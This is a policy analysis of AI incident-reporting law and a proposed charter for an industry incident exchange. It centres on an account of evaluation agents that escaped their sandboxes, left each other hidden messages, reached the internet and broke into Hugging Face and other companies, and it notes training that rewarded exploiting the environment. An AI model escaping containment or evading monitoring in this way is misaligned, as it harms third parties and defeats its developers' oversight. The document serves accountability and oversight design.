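| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
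| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the lab determines that one occurred | A new state office |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
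| White House task force | Incidents involving a lab's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still being designed |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Cases where an agent breaks its operator's controls, and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |

California exempts the reports from public records requests, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The emergency office must also report on the incidents to the legislature every year. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

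The European code gives a lab two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Labs choose whether to sign the code, but the Act requires all developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026.

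### Why the Hugging Face breach fell through

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law define a "critical safety incident" in identical terms. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

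The breach may have met parts of that definition. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But it wasn't clear that the models had tried to deceive OpenAI, or that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials may need a detailed investigation to settle such questions, although the report is meant to give them that information.

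California's legislators chose this narrow scope. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill records amendments that limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law's strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is 0.2% of that amount.

A deadline that runs from discovery can also allow a long delay between an incident and its report. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its 15-day reporting period would have started only in late September. A lab that monitored its models poorly would have longer to report an incident than one that noticed it at once.

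### The federal process

The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure was its first formal action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), but officials were still working out how labs should comply. At a meeting on 12 November, the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group also discussed letting banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, though that discussion did not clearly extend to labs.

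The standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had published more detailed advice in October. Their advice defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. The definition excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

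The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both appear to fit this definition. The agencies ask labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They also offer channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The agencies ask for much more than the state laws do, but all of this is voluntary, so officials cannot enforce it.

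The administration has begun to consider companies' fear of lawsuits. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to volunteer information about cyber threats and to propose ways of reducing the resulting liability. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. This could help a lab whose model had broken into a server, but perhaps not one whose model had filled in the wrong form, which may not count as a cyber threat. Agencies can agree not to penalise a company themselves, but keeping its report out of a private lawsuit would generally require legislation.

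### Near misses and lessons for other labs

OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make labs routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A government could therefore receive a prompt and complete report while every other lab kept the same flaw.

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that governments:

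- make labs report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases;
- specify which data labs must preserve, and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator;
- try out safe harbours for labs that report early and candidly;
- make labs plan and carry out fixes, and ensure that the lessons reach other developers.

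An exchange could do some of this through its own rules, without a new law. But it couldn't protect a lab from a lawsuit or compel an outsider to take part in an investigation.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI about compulsory reporting of near misses, arguing that broad duties could bury important cases and discourage voluntary sharing. It also warns against exchanges that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. For instance, a lab might read about a rival's sandbox escape, search its own logs and find an escape it had missed. If the law covered that escape, the lab's deadline to report it would start that day, and a lab that feared this might not search.

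The Forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but clear triggers like those proposed earlier would address it without excluding near misses altogether. Arnold and Llerena suggest that labs report less urgent matters periodically and combine or anonymise some of them. Governments could receive a quarterly summary of ordinary near misses and a separate report on any that came close to hurting someone.

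Fear of triggering a legal duty to report is a weaker argument for protecting reports from disclosure, because an exchange shouldn't help a lab avoid a report it already owes. Regulators should instead be lenient with a lab that finds an old incident while checking a rival's warning and reports it promptly.

### Three ways to connect an exchange to regulators

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It separates the choice of who receives reports from the choice of how to enforce reporting. A law could therefore require labs to report to an independent operator that had no power to punish them. The table compares that arrangement with two voluntary ones.

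| Arrangement | Candour | Accountability | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exchange, separate from regulators | Probably highest for minor incidents, but courts can still obtain records | Weak, because officials may never hear of a serious case | Low unless outsiders can check its work |
| Exchange that passes on serious cases | High for most records, lower for those near the threshold | Stronger, if the operator decides what to pass on | Higher, if it publishes how many cases it passes on |
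| Exchange required by law | Depends on whether the law protects the analysis | Strongest, if penalties are large and officials enforce them | Depends on whether the public trusts the government's oversight |

A private exchange would be the easiest to start, but it could leave officials unaware of an emergency. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recounts that a financial industry exchange learned of the ILOVEYOU computer worm in May 2000 hours before the government did, but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The worm reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. CNAS says companies at the time feared antitrust scrutiny, shareholder lawsuits and the exposure of secrets. A direct warning would have given officials more time to respond, though it might not have stopped the worm.

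If the exchange passed serious cases to regulators, it could follow INPO's practice of letting the company report first. Regulators would hear about the 10 serious incidents at the large lab in the earlier example, and the other 990 records would stay in the exchange. The lab would have a stronger reason to classify a serious incident as moderate, so the exchange's operator would need to decide which incidents meet the threshold. The operator should also pass on cases that no law covers if people outside the lab are in danger. It should usually send the facts without the lab's analysis.

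A compulsory exchange would bring in a leading lab that gains too little from sharing to join voluntarily. But legally required reports can contain very little detail. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some firms a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to submit. A good law would need to require useful detail, fund an operator that can check it, and protect the analysis from lawsuits.

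Several broader AI bills were before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could be the backstop that an exchange currently lacks. None of the three bills had become law.

Labs should therefore begin with a voluntary exchange that passes serious cases on to the government. It offers more accountability than a private exchange, and labs can start it without waiting for Congress. Meanwhile, members could ask Congress for a narrow legal privilege that protects their analysis from disclosure, and the operator could publish yearly totals of the incidents it received and the cases it passed on.

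### Would secrecy protect labs from their victims?

A privilege can keep important evidence from people trying to hold a company to account. Illinois's pharmacy regulator wanted to see Walgreens' incident reports about three pharmacists so that it could investigate possible mistakes. In 2012 a state appeals court refused, because Walgreens had prepared the reports for a patient safety organisation. A lab could similarly send its most damaging documents to an exchange and then claim that nobody else may see them.

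Supporters of such a privilege reply that victims lose nothing they would otherwise have had, because without it the company might never have written the analysis, and the original facts remain available from other sources. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can still demand the agent's logs, the commands it received and the times of any alerts, and can question the engineers under oath.

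This reply is less convincing for AI than for medicine. A patient usually knows which hospital treated them and can ask for the chart. When an AI agent enters a company's server, the company may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was, and most of the evidence belongs to the lab. Even with the logs, the victim may need expensive experts to work out why the model acted as it did, and would probably give up if the loss was small.

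A privilege for labs should therefore come with a duty to preserve the original logs and to tell identifiable victims promptly. The privilege should never cover those logs, ordinary engineering records or legally required reports. If a lab and a victim disagreed about whether a document was privileged, a judge could read it privately and decide.

Changes to liability law could also reduce the harm to victims. The draft SAFE AI Act (unrelated to the proposed SAFE exchange), one of the bills Hashim and colleagues describe, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims didn't have to prove that the lab had been careless, they would need its private analysis much less. They would still need to show that the lab's model had caused the damage, which is another reason to preserve the logs and make agents easier to trace.

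## A model charter for an AI incident exchange, tested on five cases

The ten-clause charter below is a new proposal for a voluntary exchange, and no lab or standards body has adopted it. It combines rules from lenders, estate agents and nuclear plants with a few that no industry has tried. The note after each clause gives its main precedent and marks where support is weak.

### The charter

1. Purpose. Members share records of incidents and near misses so that other developers can prevent the same failures. They may use the records only for safety and security, never for marketing or ordinary product development. Precedent: the Frontier Model Forum's limits on use.

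2. Reporting. A member must report whenever one of its models, released or not, acts on a real system outside its test or task, uses credentials or permissions that nobody gave it, disables or evades monitoring, or causes injury, financial loss or exposure of private data. It sends a notice within three days of an employee first noticing the event, an account within 30 days and a full analysis within 90. A member with nothing to report files a nil return each quarter, signed by a senior executive. Precedent: INPO's deadlines and British lenders' nil returns.

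3. Access. The operator sends urgent warnings to every registered developer within two working days of receiving a notice. Members also receive accounts and analyses, as long as they supply their own. A member that receives a test must run it within 30 days and report the result. A lab can ask the operator to hold back technical details for up to 30 days while it fixes a flaw. Precedent: British lenders' reciprocity and Northwest MLS's First Look. Weak support, because no pool has combined strict reciprocity with free warnings.

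4. Checking. Members keep logs of their models' actions for two years, with a copy that the teams running the models can't alter. The exchange chooses and pays auditors, who compare the logs with the reports. Staff and outsiders can contact the operator directly, and a member must answer the operator's questions within two days. Precedent: INPO's inspections. Weak support, because outside certification made no measurable difference to chemical companies.

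5. Penalties. If a report is late or incomplete, the operator writes to the lab's chief executive. If a lab has concealed an incident, it loses access to detailed records until it files what is missing and passes an audit. If it does so repeatedly, the exchange expels it. Missing logs count as concealment. The operator tells insurers and customers that rely on membership about every suspension. Precedent: INPO's escalation and its link to an insurer. Weak support, because no insurer or customer has agreed to take part.

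6. Admission and appeal. Any company that develops or runs advanced models can join by meeting published conditions on security and logging and handing over its serious incidents from the past two years. No member votes on an application. Except in an emergency, a member facing suspension or expulsion gets a written charge and 30 days to answer. Three people with no stake in any lab decide the case, and the member can appeal to an outside arbitrator. Precedent: *Associated Press* and *Realty Multi-List*.

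7. Excluded information. The operator deletes prices, launch dates, training schedules, hiring plans and customers' names before releasing a record. Members may not use the exchange to discuss refusing a customer or delaying a model. Precedent: *Container Corporation* and the estate agents' commission field.

8. Operator and funding. An independent non-profit runs the exchange and owns the records. Labs hold a minority of its board seats, nobody pays more than a quarter of its budget, and it keeps six months' spending in reserve. A member that leaves must give a year's notice, keep reporting during that year and leave its old records in the pool. Precedent: ORX's rule for departing banks and the shrinking of the US government's AIS.

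9. Regulators and victims. The operator reminds a member of any report that the law requires, and tells the regulator if the member still doesn't file it. It also alerts the authorities to any incident that endangers people outside the lab. Members promptly tell any victims they can identify. Precedent: INPO's practice with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

10. Review. Every two years, an outside reviewer publishes a report on how well the exchange is working. The board can then change any rule by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Precedent: the inspector general's audits of AIS, and the vetoes that held back reform among British lenders.

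The numbers in the charter are judgements. For example, the three-day deadline for a notice is shorter than the one INPO gives a power station and longer than the one a listing service gives a brokerage that has advertised a home. Labs may also worry about filing everything twice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the Forum wants its own channel to work alongside new incident-reporting channels, so a shared form should be possible.

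### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. OpenAI had put them in sandboxes without internet access and meant them to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages on a shared internal server and to reach the internet.

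Many of the agents were stuck on their test tasks, and they went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident came from those 198.

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August.

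| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, by the end of the month |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents moving through OpenAI's network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared server, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Security staff, who don't yet see how serious the messages are |
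| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents get back online the same day | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents and says it has told the police | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it links them to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
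| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers the public. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

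For several days, neither company understood its part in the incident. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

### What other labs then found

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encouraged other labs to do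 the same.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors had given Meta's and Anthropic's models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get it. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta's chief executive with questions about the company's safeguards, an example of the attention a lab attracts by disclosing an incident.

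Google's three cases became public on 18 September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few labs without a disclosed lapse. The break-ins dated from May, and Google had known about them since July. Willison (2026) reports that Google disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Google said that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems.

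The three later disclosures also had a testing firm in common. Irregular worked on Anthropic's tests, Meta's (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*), and Google's (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Outsiders found more incidents. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government archive on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce discovered the attempts and told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce didn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched those of OpenAI's agents around that time.

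### Running the breach through the charter

Suppose all these labs had belonged to the exchange by May. The time limit for reporting under clause 2 begins when an employee notices an event, so OpenAI would have had four occasions to report. In the table, OpenAI and the operator each take all the time allowed.

| When OpenAI staff noticed | Notice due | Warning due | Compared with the break-in on 11 July | Compared with the admission on 21 July |
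|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 May | 3 June | 5 June | 36 days before | 46 days before |
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 9 days before | 19 days before |
| 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 1 day before | 11 days before |
| 19 July | 22 July | 24 July | 13 days after | 3 days after |

The first occasion offered the most time, but OpenAI could easily have missed it under the charter too. The team that saw an agent online in May might have argued that opening a web page isn't "acting on a real system". Clause 2 therefore needs a fifth trigger for when a model reaches the internet, another agent or any other system that its developer meant to keep it away from.

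A harder problem is that the people who led the July response didn't understand how significant the messages were, even though another team had seen some of the activity in May. A report to the operator might have stalled in the same way, so the charter should let any employee send a one-line notice without a manager's approval. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for raising concerns, and now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

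OpenAI would more likely have reported on 5 July, when it opened a security incident. A warning on 10 July would have given Hugging Face one day to prepare, and Hugging Face might not have received it, because warnings go to developers under clause 3 (access). The clause should also cover companies that host models or test data. Even then, Hugging Face couldn't have worked out what to fix from a message that some lab's agents had got online.

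Other labs would have gained more. A warning on 5 June could have started Anthropic's search more than six weeks sooner, and the organisations that hadn't noticed the break-ins might have heard about them sooner. Google's incidents in May had already happened, but Google might have found them before July. Clause 2 would also have required Google to report them even though they caused no harm, because its model had entered real systems with passwords nobody had given it.

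The exchange might also have spotted the connection with Irregular. If one lab had reported that a test run with Irregular had been left open to the internet, the operator could have asked Irregular's other customers to check their settings. Irregular isn't a lab, so the charter doesn't oblige it to report. Members should write a duty to report into their contracts with testing firms. Under clause 7 (excluded information), the operator would have to describe the fault without advising anyone to drop the supplier.

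Clause 4 (checking) would have given Hugging Face somewhere to ask whose agents had attacked it. If it had asked on 16 July, every member would have had to answer by 18 July, two days before OpenAI worked it out. OpenAI needed only a day to make the connection once it started looking, so an answer on 18 July might have stopped the agents before they gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July.

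Much would have stayed the same under the charter. The operator has no power to stop a lab's test, and no rival could have warned OpenAI about flaws that nobody had discovered. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI went public faster than the charter requires and published a full technical report on 26 August, well within the 90 days clause 2 allows.

An exchange should turn lessons from that report into tests. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools failed. It also found that the safeguards in its public products, which had been off, could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. Another lab could give its agents a task with no solution and see whether they stop or try to exploit their surroundings.

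OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the missed warning in May. According to The Decoder, METR has called for labs to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Clause 4 should add that the operator, not the lab, sets the dates and questions for any investigation of a serious incident.

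Regulators would not have learned much sooner, since OpenAI identified itself as the source only a day before announcing it publicly. But clause 9 (regulators and victims) would cover a gap in European law, because the charter applies whether or not a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report applies only once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack never was.

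The breach also revealed a problem that the charter doesn't address. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models. Under clause 9, members should agree to give any verified victim that kind of access within hours.

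### A member hides a serious near miss

In this invented case, during an internal test in March, an agent at a member lab finds the password to a hospital's records and tries to log in. The hospital has already changed the password, so the login fails. A manager tells the team not to write the episode up, and an executive who knows nothing about it signs the quarterly nil return. In September an engineer reports the episode to the operator.

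Clause 4 holds in this case because it gave the engineer somewhere to report the incident and requires the lab to have kept the March logs. If the lab has deleted them, clause 5 (penalties) treats the deletion as concealment. The manager's instruction would help the panel tell concealment from an honest mistake.

Clause 2 applies less clearly, because the login failed, and the lab could argue that its agent never "used" the password. The trigger should read "uses or tries to use".

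The charter also gives the lab little reason to change its mind in the meantime. Suppose that reporting the near miss would do the lab 3 units of harm in embarrassment and staff time, that getting caught would do it 10 in all, and that the operator has a 40% chance of catching it. Staying silent does the lab 4 units of harm on average, so it will come forward only if the penalty for reporting late is less than 1. Clause 5 should therefore require only a correction from a lab that comes forward before anyone asks, at least the first time. To stop labs from delaying every report, the operator could publish how often each lab uses this concession.

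### The leading lab threatens to leave

Suppose the operator accuses the largest member of concealment. That lab supplies two-thirds of the records and a quarter of the budget, and says it will leave unless the operator drops the case.

Clause 8 (operator and funding) protects the budget and the archive, and it keeps the lab's reports coming for another year.

After that, the clause can't replace what the lab would have reported. In the earlier example of uneven experience, the lab's departure would cut the remaining members' chance of learning about at least one incident in a year from 95% to 63%. The lab would still get urgent warnings as a registered developer, so it would lose less by leaving than the others might hope.

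The charter should say that resigning doesn't end a case. The panel would still reach a decision, and the operator would report it to the insurers and customers named in clause 5. If none of them cared, the threat to resign would work, so an exchange needs at least one backstop before it accuses its largest member.

The operator could also ask the lab why it finds reporting so burdensome. If the lab is worried about leaks, the operator could offer tighter limits on who reads the records. It should offer them to every member, because a private deal with the leading lab would encourage other members to threaten to leave.

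### A rejected rival sues

A start-up sells a coding agent for half what members charge. The operator rejects the start-up's application because the start-up doesn't meet the security standard, which requires every member to keep records in a separate, guarded data centre at a cost of $2 million a year. The start-up sues, alleging a group boycott.

Clause 6 (admission and appeal) helps the exchange because the condition was public and applied to everyone, and no lab voted on the application. The start-up also still gets urgent warnings under clause 3. But engineers from the large labs wrote the standard, and a judge would probably ask whether the exchange could protect its records in a less restrictive way. It could, by letting the start-up read them on the operator's system.

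The exchange might well lose this case. Clause 6 should let an applicant meet any condition by an equally safe method, and only board members with no ties to a lab should approve the conditions. The draft also gives a right of appeal to members but not to applicants. An arbitrator could have settled this dispute in a few weeks, before it reached a court.

### A confidential report leaks

A newspaper publishes a lab's analysis of a failed safeguard and names the lab. Two other labs use the same safeguard and haven't fixed it yet.

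Clause 1 (purpose) forbids this use of a record, and the emergency exception in clause 6 lets the operator cut off a member that is still leaking. But clause 5 punishes only late reports and concealment, so it needs a penalty for deliberate misuse. The charter also has no rule for what the operator should do about the flaw, which attackers can now read about. Clause 3 should end any 30-day delay as soon as details become public. It should also require the operator to spend that same day contacting every lab with the same flaw.

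Finding the source of a leak would be difficult. If ten people at each of six labs had access, there would be 60 suspects, plus the operator's staff. The operator could log who opens each record and give each lab a slightly different wording, but a careful journalist would paraphrase it. Giving fewer people access would reduce leaks, but it would also let fewer engineers use the lesson.

The leaker may also have had a good reason, such as a danger that the lab was ignoring. The charter should protect staff who take a concern to the operator or a regulator, but it can't promise the same protection to someone who hands the whole file to a newspaper. It also can't stop people from using the article in a lawsuit against the lab.

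### Measures that an outsider could check

Outsiders can't read the records, so the operator should publish a few figures each year. But labs or the operator could make any of these figures look better without making anyone safer.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per member | Split one incident into several | Count distinct failures that met a trigger |
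| Share of serious records from the largest member | Other labs exaggerate minor incidents | Have the operator decide what is serious |
| Time to alert | Start the clock late, or send an alert too vague to use | Measure from the first sign in the logs, and ask recipients whether they could act |
| Share of alerts acted on | Mark an alert "no change needed" without checking | Count labs that ran the test, and have auditors repeat a sample |
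| Incidents first learned of elsewhere | File a notice after a journalist calls | Publish a dated fingerprint of every notice |

Time to alert depends on the starting point. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have claimed two days by counting from the alert on 19 July to its public admission, but the figure is 56 days counting from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. The operator should publish both figures, because a large difference between them shows that a lab was slow to notice the problem or to pass on what it knew.

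Incidents that the exchange first learns of from other sources are more informative than the number of reports it receives, because they show what it missed. Outsiders can find some of these incidents in public sources. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also started a month-by-month log of harm to third parties, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

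To compare incidents that become public with its own records, the exchange must be able to prove when it received each notice. It could add random characters to the notice, so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish the digital fingerprint of the result on the day the notice arrives. If the incident later becomes public, the operator can reveal the notice and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Google's three incidents would have passed this test if Google had filed them in July, but not if it had waited until the newspaper called in September.

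The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how many serious incidents the exchange is missing. Suppose it receives 40 in a year, while researchers, journalists and victims separately uncover ten, six of which are already in its records. If those ten are typical, the exchange holds about 60% of all serious incidents, so the total is about 67 and about 27 are missing. Ten is a small sample, so the true total could plausibly be from about 46 to 150.

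The estimate would probably also be too optimistic. Outsiders mostly find incidents that reach other people's systems, and a lab has more reason to report an incident it expects outsiders to find than one that stayed internal.
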